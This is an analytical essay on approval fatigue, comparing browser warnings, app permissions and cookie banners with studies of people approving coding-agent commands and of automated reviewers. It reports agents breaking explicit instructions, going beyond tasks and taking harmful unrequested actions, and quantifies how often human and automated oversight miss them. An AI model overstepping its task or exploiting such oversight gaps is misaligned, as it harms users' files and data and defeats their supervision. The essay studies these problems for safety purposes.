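Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using visual searches like those of airport baggage screeners. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, and describes it as particularly stubborn.

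The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell targets from other things (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before reporting one (their criterion):

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a screener starts with a catch rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. If the catch rate falls to 70% while sensitivity stays the same, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.8%. The screener can still recognize a target as well as before, but needs more evidence to report one. In 1,000 images with 10 targets, the screener would raise about 62 fewer false alarms and miss about 2 more targets. The screener makes fewer mistakes overall, but this is an improvement only if a miss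 isn't much worse than a false alarm. For an agent's user, reporting nothing means clicking "Allow", and one miss could do far more harm than 62 unnecessary refusals.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in criterion as a consistent finding. It also reports recent studies, on road hazards and on identifying abnormal blood cells, in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Such feedback teaches people how rare the targets are. The feedback agent users get can make a wrong approval look right, because the work continues and nothing seems wrong whether the action they approved was harmless or quietly leaked data.

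Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Dewis, Hout and colleagues gave none in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and still found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. The causal claim is less secure than the title suggests, because mind wandering was self-reported and the researchers couldn't assign anyone to do it.

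If they are right, the prevalence effect is closer to vigilance decline than researchers had assumed. But in vigilance experiments, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signal is brief, whereas a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on. An approval prompt that waits for a click likewise gives a distracted user time to come back and read it, unless they have already pressed Enter by reflex. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* lists such reflexive responses as one cause of misses. It also found that inserting test images with known targets was no better than having two people screen each image.

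### Trusting the system that asks

Automation bias could affect even the first prompt, because it doesn't depend on repetition or rarity. The standard review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), distinguishes errors of omission, where people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow the system's bad advice. Approving an agent's harmful command is closest to an error of commission. Experts and novices make both kinds of error, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent them. Complacency, the related problem of monitoring an automated system too little, arises mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention, as they normally do when someone has given an agent a job so that they can do something else.

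The review is older than today's agents, so we can't use it to estimate how large the bias is with them. We can't use the warning experiments either, because they leave out the relationship between user and agent that produces the bias. A browser warning gives people a reason to stop, while an approval prompt asks them to allow an action proposed by the agent they have already trusted with the task. If the agent has done good work all afternoon, that record gives even a user who reads every word a reason to click "Allow".

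## Field measurements of browser warnings, app permissions and cookie banners

The people in those experiments had little to lose and had tasks to finish. Millions of people make similar decisions in browsers, on phones and on websites, with their own passwords and files at stake. Many of them pay more attention than the laboratory results suggest, and their responses depend heavily on the dialog's design.

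### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt examined 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in May and June 2013. The browsers recorded whether each user turned back or clicked through to the site. Malware warnings were about sites that could infect the computer, and phishing warnings were about sites that trick people into giving away passwords. SSL warnings appeared when the browser couldn't verify that it had a private connection to the genuine site. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

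| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers used the same Google list of malware and phishing sites, which had so few errors that nearly all of these warnings were correct. The share of users who turned back is therefore a good estimate of the catch rate. That share was 91–93% in Firefox and 77–82% in Chrome. Among the students in Vance and colleagues' app store, the catch rate had fallen to 55% after three weeks of identical dialogs.

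An agent's user has a harder job, though. The browser had already identified the danger, which an approval prompt often leaves to the user.

SSL warnings are harder to interpret. They can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has misconfigured something. Earlier research had found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. A user who clicks through may have correctly judged that nothing is wrong or may not have read the warning, and the browser's records don't show which. We therefore can't calculate a catch rate from either Chrome's 70.2% or Claude Code's 93%.

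Even comparing the two browsers is risky, because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site and Chrome didn't. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who gets warnings on two sites, leaves one of them, and visits the other nine times. Firefox would show this person two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome would show ten and record 90%, although the person did the same thing. An "Always allow" button on an agent's prompt has a similar effect, because it removes later prompts that the user would have approved. The approval rate can therefore fall without the user becoming more careful.

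Chrome also blocked users from some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, when the connection looked wrong. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The warning's design explains another part. When Google later tried a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of users who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%, according to Felt, Ainslie and colleagues in *Improving SSL Warnings*.

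The 2013 data do contain signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted certificate issuers, the most common SSL error, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer. They also clicked through the common warning faster. Habituation could explain this, but so could learning from experience, since a site with an untrusted certificate triggers the warning on every visit and its regular users may know it to be harmless. Following individuals over time might have helped to separate the two explanations, but Akhawe and Felt had too few warnings per person to do that.

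Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. On Linux, whose users tend to be more technical, people clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. Linux offers no special protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more confident in their computers' security, more curious about blocked sites, or annoyed at being patronized. Developers, who often use coding agents, may therefore be no more cautious with permission prompts than other people, though operating system is only a rough proxy for skill.

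In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users at the moment they met a real warning. People's reasons for obeying or ignoring it were varied and depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. That is some evidence against blaming every click on fatigue, but people can't easily report what they failed to notice. Browser warnings are also rare. By 2015 most Chrome users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so their attention had far more time to recover between warnings than it does between a coding agent's prompts.

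### What Chrome's redesign changed

In 2014 Google replaced Chrome's SSL warning, which said that the server had presented a certificate from an entity the operating system didn't trust. The new warning said "Your connection is not private" and that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. It also made the safe choice a bright blue button and moved the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that the layout is meant to steer users toward one option.

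They tested the text and the layout separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. With the old text and old layout, 30.9% of users turned back. Changing only the text made almost no difference (32.1%), but changing both the text and the layout raised the share to 58.3%. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share turning back rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, which suggests that the increase was not due to novelty.

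Understanding hardly improved. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might give the computer malware or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose the hacker reading the email, up from 38%, but guessing would have given 50%. They also asked what information a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% gave the right answer, bank statements. Most thought everything was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

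The redesign therefore probably improved control, but it did little for informed consent, since most of the extra people who turned back were following a cue. Some of them must have turned back from harmless sites. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings reflected real attacks, so they don't know how much of the improvement came from people avoiding attacks and how much from people avoiding harmless sites. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a browser warning, but an agent that steered its user towards "Deny" on every prompt would soon be useless.

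Google has since tried to keep warnings rare. In *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), it announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before opening a public site without encryption. Asking every time would have meant a warning on roughly one page load in fifty, so Chrome would skip sites the user visits regularly and those on private networks. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. The trial didn't measure how well people decided when a warning appeared.

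Chrome accepts some risk in exchange, because a familiar unencrypted site is no safer than a new one. An agent that stopped prompting for familiar commands would take a larger risk, because the script behind a familiar command can change.

### App permissions, before and after installation

Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions when someone installed an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether users paid attention to these permissions and understood them. In 2012 they surveyed 308 users online and studied 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

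Android later moved to asking for permission when an app tries to use something, such as the camera, and let users refuse one permission while keeping the app. This gives people some context, and they use it when deciding. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries for 30 days, recording their decisions and asking for their reasons on the spot. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they hadn't expected as one they had, a difference that wouldn't appear if they approved everything by reflex.

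Surprise at a permission request is a useful signal, but an expected request can still be harmful. A navigation app can ask for the user's location when the user expects it to and then sell the data. In the same study, people denied requests that came with an explanation about half as often as those without one. Perhaps the explanations helped people understand why the app needed the permission, or perhaps any reason was enough to reassure them. App developers write these explanations, so a developer with bad intentions can write a reassuring one. Agents that describe their own proposed actions create the same problem.

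Asking later doesn't seem to have solved the problem of understanding, either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* combines the permission settings of 4,636 Android users with interviews and internet surveys of 1,559 people. Only 6.1% of users could accurately work out what a permission group covered from the information the phone provided. So people may refuse a surprising request for good reasons and still not know what they are agreeing to when they accept an expected one.

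### Licence terms and trained acceptance

Software licences may be the best-known example of text that people agree to without reading. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. In Ploug and Holm's Danish survey, people claimed to read the conditions 37% of the time on average. The two studies covered different services and countries, but the gap is so large that people probably overstate how much they read.

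Ignoring a licence could be sensible, because the shopper can rarely change its terms. It would matter more if years of clicking "I accept" taught people to accept other dialogs that look similar. *Trained to accept?*, by Böhme and Köpsell, is the closest thing to a field test of this idea. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog, varying features such as the politeness of the request and the button text.

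Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, although research in social psychology had suggested that polite requests would get more agreement. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to separate careful answers from automatic ones. They conclude that politeness probably has a small positive effect, but that the tendency to accept familiar-looking dialogs automatically outweighs it.

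The experiment randomized the dialogs, so it is good evidence that their appearance changed people's answers. It is weaker evidence that years of using other software had trained them to accept. People may also have accepted the licence-like versions because they believed they had no choice, and the voluntary wording may have corrected that belief. Their consent would then be defective for a different reason, because they paid attention but didn't realize they could refuse. The participants were also users of a privacy tool, who presumably cared more than most people about what they were agreeing to.

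### Cookie banners and dark patterns

Cookie banners are probably the most familiar case of consent fatigue. They ask whether a website may store small files on a visitor's device, often to track the visitor for advertising. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) found that more than 60% of popular websites in Europe displayed them after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Its three experiments varied the banner shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower part of the screen. They were also more willing to accept tracking when given a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

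That second result shows that more detailed choices can reduce approvals, but it isn't clear that the people who approved less had thought harder. Some may just have been unwilling to tick several boxes. The same uncertainty would apply to detailed permission prompts for agents.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized the cookie banners that participants saw as they browsed many websites. Participants accepted all cookies more than half of the time, even when the design didn't push them either way. Placing an option behind an extra click strongly shifted choices towards whatever was easier to reach. An earlier version of the work, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (2024), found this to be the most effective of the dark patterns it tested, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make.

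Chrome's redesigned warning also put the riskier option behind an extra click. Google used the technique to protect users and websites use it to get users' data, but in both cases the layout changes what many people choose.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered American adults a dubious data-protection plan and randomly varied how hard it was to refuse. With a neutral choice, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns, such as labeling acceptance as "recommended", raised this to 25.8%. Aggressive ones, which made people go through a series of further screens to refuse, raised it to 41.9%. The aggressive version angered many participants, but the mild one caused little backlash, which makes it more attractive to a company.

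These experiments are the best argument that careless clicking is not a fixed human trait. Similar people accepted the same plan nearly four times as often under one design as under another, and the new Chrome layout nearly doubled the share of users who turned back from a warning. Whoever designs an approval prompt therefore has a lot of influence over the answers. But none of the designs reliably improved people's understanding of what they were deciding, and a designer who tracks only approval and refusal rates won't notice that.

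### The EU's attempt to reduce the number of banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the cookie rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One stated aim was to "limit consent fatigue", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The most ambitious part would have required websites to follow a signal from the browser, so that people could set one standing preference instead of answering a banner on each site.

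The member states have rejected the browser signal. A draft from June 2026 had already dropped it, after lobbying by Google, according to PPC Land. The privacy group noyb objected that Europeans would keep wasting billions of clicks a year. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* describes an open letter that 19 digital-rights groups published in September in favor of the Commission's plan.

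On October 21 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position without the signal. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the rules that replaced it, websites would need no consent for six listed purposes, including counting their audience and measuring ads matched only to the page. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again, down from six in the June draft.

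Approval rates don't show how many times a person refused before agreeing. If a site can ask again on every visit, it can count someone who refuses nine times and then gives in as having consented. Agents can wear people down in the same way by proposing a slightly different command after each refusal. The Council's waiting period would limit repeated requests for cookies, but people would still have to answer a separate banner on each site that wants to track them.

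None of this is law yet. The Council can't start negotiating until the European Parliament has its own position, and the camps there still disagreed widely in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Parliament's position is expected in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), so the browser signal could still return in the negotiations that follow.

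## Experiments on whether people catch dangerous agent requests

Since mid-2026 there has been more direct evidence than that from browser warnings and cookie banners, which only partly resemble an agent's approval prompt. The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on August 7, a week before the company began making automated review the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The experiment is strong evidence that people often approve dangerous requests, but much weaker evidence about why.

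### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the same commands.

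The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while automated review blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused only 6 that automated review allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
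| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points, and a split of 800 to 6 is far too lopsided to be due to chance.

The table gives little evidence that adding human review to automated review catches many more dangerous commands. The testers caught 5% of the commands that automated review let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. So the commands that were hard for the model were probably hard for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts, each already marked as suspicious, might add more.

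Better disclosure can't do much for informed consent if people don't read the prompt. The earlier prompt for `setup.sh` hid everything the developer needed to know, so a better description might have helped. Here the danger was visible in the prompt, and 86% of testers still approved it. Some testers may have understood the command and thought it harmless on a machine set up for a study, but that probably doesn't explain most of the 910 approvals.

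### Fatigue or different people

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Automated review caught a similar share throughout, so the later commands probably weren't just harder to recognize.

The decline may well be approval fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares people who saw it early with other people who saw it late, and doesn't measure how any one person's attention changed. If the software chose the command's position at random, the two groups should be much alike, and the extra prompts the late group saw first are the likely cause of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position was random.

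If the dangerous command instead always appeared half an hour into the session, a careful tester might have answered 15 prompts by then and a hasty one 60. The hasty tester would be in the "50 or more" group and would probably approve the command, but they would have been just as hasty at the start. The catch rate would fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention had declined. Randomizing the command's position would mostly fix this, although testers whose sessions ended before the fiftieth prompt still couldn't appear in the late group.

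Following the same people over time avoids the problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in their earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in their latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

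Differences between people can't explain that rise, but better code could. The makers of all four main agents updated them during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They argue that the decline in comments points to habituation, because reviewers who had come to trust the agents for good reasons would still inspect the code just as closely. I don't find this very convincing, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on. Reviewing a code change is also a longer and more deliberate task than answering a prompt.

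Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in Anthropic's experiment, it explains few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874. The early testers' 17% catch rate may already reflect some habituation, because the brain's response to a warning drops as early as the second exposure and the testers may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. But Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiments found a lot of inattention after a single earlier dialog. Shorter sessions alone would probably not make manual approval a good safeguard.

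### How far the result reaches

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. In Busse and colleagues' experiment, the chance of losing 50 cents reduced wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. A similar improvement here would raise the catch rate from 13.6% to roughly 27%. The tasks were too different for this to be more than a guess, but it suggests that stakes would need a much larger effect here to bring the catch rate near 89%. Developers working on their own code would also know which files and servers were important, which testers in an unfamiliar environment might not.

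It is unclear how skilled the testers were, because Anthropic gives no information about their experience. It calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart (reproduced in Willison 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Their skill matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does may approve it even after reading every word.

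Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it built the automated reviewer and was about to make it the default. But a gap this large is unlikely to come from small choices in the analysis. The choice of commands matters more, and the company hasn't published the list or said how many different commands there were. If the 1,053 sessions reused a few dozen commands, the 89% depends heavily on how the reviewer handles those.

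The automated reviewer's catch rate varies with the material. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that automated review missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent went beyond what the user had asked for. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or level of risk isn't. Plainly dangerous commands are an easier test for a model, and they should be easier for people too, which makes people's result of 13.6% more worrying.

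No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, accepted its main conclusion and agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that automated review still let through 11% of the commands. Willison also asked for more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim about how well automated review resists attacks.

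Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live production systems, despite the 13.6% catch rate. The two can be reconciled if careful review differs from routine clicking. Anthropic drew that distinction in an earlier engineering post, writing that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. The experiment measured what a large group of people did during routine work, so it doesn't show how well a careful engineer would review one important command with time to think.

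In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would also become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. The tester study covered only coding, so it can't show how often people would catch dangerous requests in other tasks, such as sending email. Their catch rate could be higher there, because most people can judge whether an email should go to a particular address more easily than they can judge a shell command.

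### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic reports how often the testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused harmless ones. Without the second number, we can't tell whether they recognized danger at all. A tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have a catch rate of about 14%.

The formula for sensitivity from the research on rare targets helps here. If the testers also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their sensitivity was zero. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in daily use, and if we borrow that figure for the testers' false-alarm rate,

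sensitivity = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78.

A sensitivity of 0.78 would mean the testers had some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but not much. The baggage screener in the earlier example had a sensitivity of about 2.95. The 0.78 is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

The experimenters could have settled this with a simple control, swapping in a harmless but equally unfamiliar command in some sessions. If testers had refused it as often as the dangerous one, that would have shown that the 143 refusals were mostly a reaction to an unfamiliar command.

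The August results also lack a false-alarm rate for the automated reviewer. In earlier tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Those tests used a different dataset and an earlier version of the reviewer, but the low rate makes it unlikely that the reviewer reaches its 89% catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

### A game in which players expected danger

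People performed very differently in a public browser game. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock and lost points both for approving threats and for blocking safe commands. On average they missed about a third of the threats, but they caught 88.3% of the most obviously destructive ones, close to the rate automated review achieved on Anthropic's commands.

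The players knew they were being tested and that their job was to find threats. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Players had also chosen to play a game about agent security, and many probably knew the subject well. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap between 66% and 13.6%, and comparing the two studies can't show how much each one contributed.

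Still, the game suggests that many people can recognize dangerous commands, at least when they are looking for them. The catch rate depends on what people expect and what they think their job is, so there is no single number for how well people review agents. An agent's user normally thinks their job is to get the task done.

The game also provides data on false alarms, which Anthropic's study lacks. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time, while 7% of players approved every command.

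A false-alarm rate of one in five is tolerable in a short game but not at work. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses 20% of harmless requests will refuse about 200 harmless requests for every dangerous one they receive. Most people would stop using the agent, or stop reviewing its requests, long before that. The game is therefore better evidence of whether people can recognize threats than of how well they would do so over a month of ordinary use.

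The game provides little evidence about fatigue because each play lasted only about ten decisions. Wauters found that players improved over the first few commands and missed more towards the end, but by then they were also running out of time.

### When people look and still miss the problem

Most users also fail to notice when someone has turned an agent against them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people by Li, Dai and colleagues, only 8.6% noticed anything wrong in the basic condition.

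Checking can also fail when nobody is attacking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They did some checking for the silent defects too, but often missed them and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

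This experiment tested how people check finished work, not how they answer approval prompts. But a harmful command can also be a silent defect. If it copies a password to another server and the project still runs as expected, the user sees no failure to react to. Making people spend longer on the prompt would help those who hadn't read it, but not those who had read it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

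Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times they had accepted output without evaluating it. One said, "I know I am doing it. I know it is not good", and called it a problem of discipline. Another said that when really busy they might not even realize they were doing it. The first person is choosing to skip the check and might validly consent to the risk, but the second isn't making that choice. An approval log would look the same for both.

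Some of the interviewees started paying attention again after they saw a mistake. One said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". A user can delete a false citation before anyone else sees it, but if an agent wipes a folder, reading prompts carefully from then on comes too late to prevent the loss.

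## Usage records, problem reports and surveys of people who use agents

Anthropic's usage records, unlike its tester study, come from people doing their own work with their own files at stake. But the records can't show what share of dangerous requests people caught, because nobody knows how many of the requests were dangerous.

### Plans and single actions

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's first report of 2026 and 97% in its August post. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but Claude may also have proposed fewer things they disliked, or the mix of users may have changed. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the figure alone is weak evidence of that.

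The August post also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. So people who use agents don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen, which the 97% figure alone couldn't show.

One likely reason for the difference is that users care more about what the agent will do than how it will do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judge who made each decision. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. A plan is also written in ordinary language and usually arrives before the agent has done much work, so changing course wastes little.

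But plans may contain more to object to. Someone who rejects a plan often just wants a different feature, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems either. A plan also covers a whole task, while a prompt covers one step. If users refused 3% of prompts at random, they would refuse at least one prompt in a 16-prompt task about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16), the same as the rejection rate for a single plan.

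The gap is still useful to a designer who can interrupt users only a few times, because showing them one plan leads to about as many refusals as showing them 13 prompts. However, the plan usually doesn't include the dangerous command.

### Permission given in advance

The approval rate counts only the prompts that appear, and many users have reduced how many they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, a program that runs other programs. That is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete or upload files just as a shell command can.

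It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited permission. Otherwise, about half did. Either way, the share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. All these figures predate the August change that made automated review the default.

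Writing a rule takes some thought, so it is more likely to reflect informed consent than the fifty-first click on a prompt, but I doubt that most of these rules do. A developer who is tired of approving test scripts may deliberately allow all Python commands without realizing that this also covers a script that uploads their passwords.

### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work that Claude does between one user message and the next stop.)

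Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt. This is plausible, and if it is right, supervision has fallen less than careful clicking has.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that users supervised the agent as closely as before. Without prompts, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent mid-task, so we'd expect more interruptions even from people who were watching less closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

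The most experienced users were also heavy users, who may have preferred automatic approval from their first week. The study covered accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and was published the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day.

Most interruptions also seem to be about the quality of the work. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

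Monitoring works well for mistakes that unfold slowly. A user can stop an agent halfway through the wrong redesign, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it.

Records from outside Anthropic also show users actively supervising agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. These were early adopters, and people who publish their sessions may supervise more carefully than most. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months of the study, but that doesn't show whether individuals interrupt more as they gain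 experience.

Correcting an agent after it acts is often good enough. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 10% it had gone beyond the task. About 90% of the episodes took up the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. But the study counted a problem only if the developer complained about it in the conversation, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

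### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurred under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database.

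Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so automated review may not have caused the difference. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Those who follow this advice use manual approval where serious harm is most likely, which would raise the figure for manual approval even if they reviewed every command well.

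The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose manual and automated modes each had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 6 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated ones, although the two modes were equally safe. We'd need to know what share of each mode's sessions the systems flagged to rule this out.

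The comparison may also be biased the other way, understating the benefit of automated review. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated review than under the previous default. If the sessions with automated review contained more actions, each session had more chances to go wrong.

If the grading model has the same blind spots as the reviewing model, it will miss some of the harm that the reviewer let through, which would make automated review look safer than it is. The grader also had to decide what the user had "explicitly asked for", which Anthropic's reviewing model had often gotten wrong.

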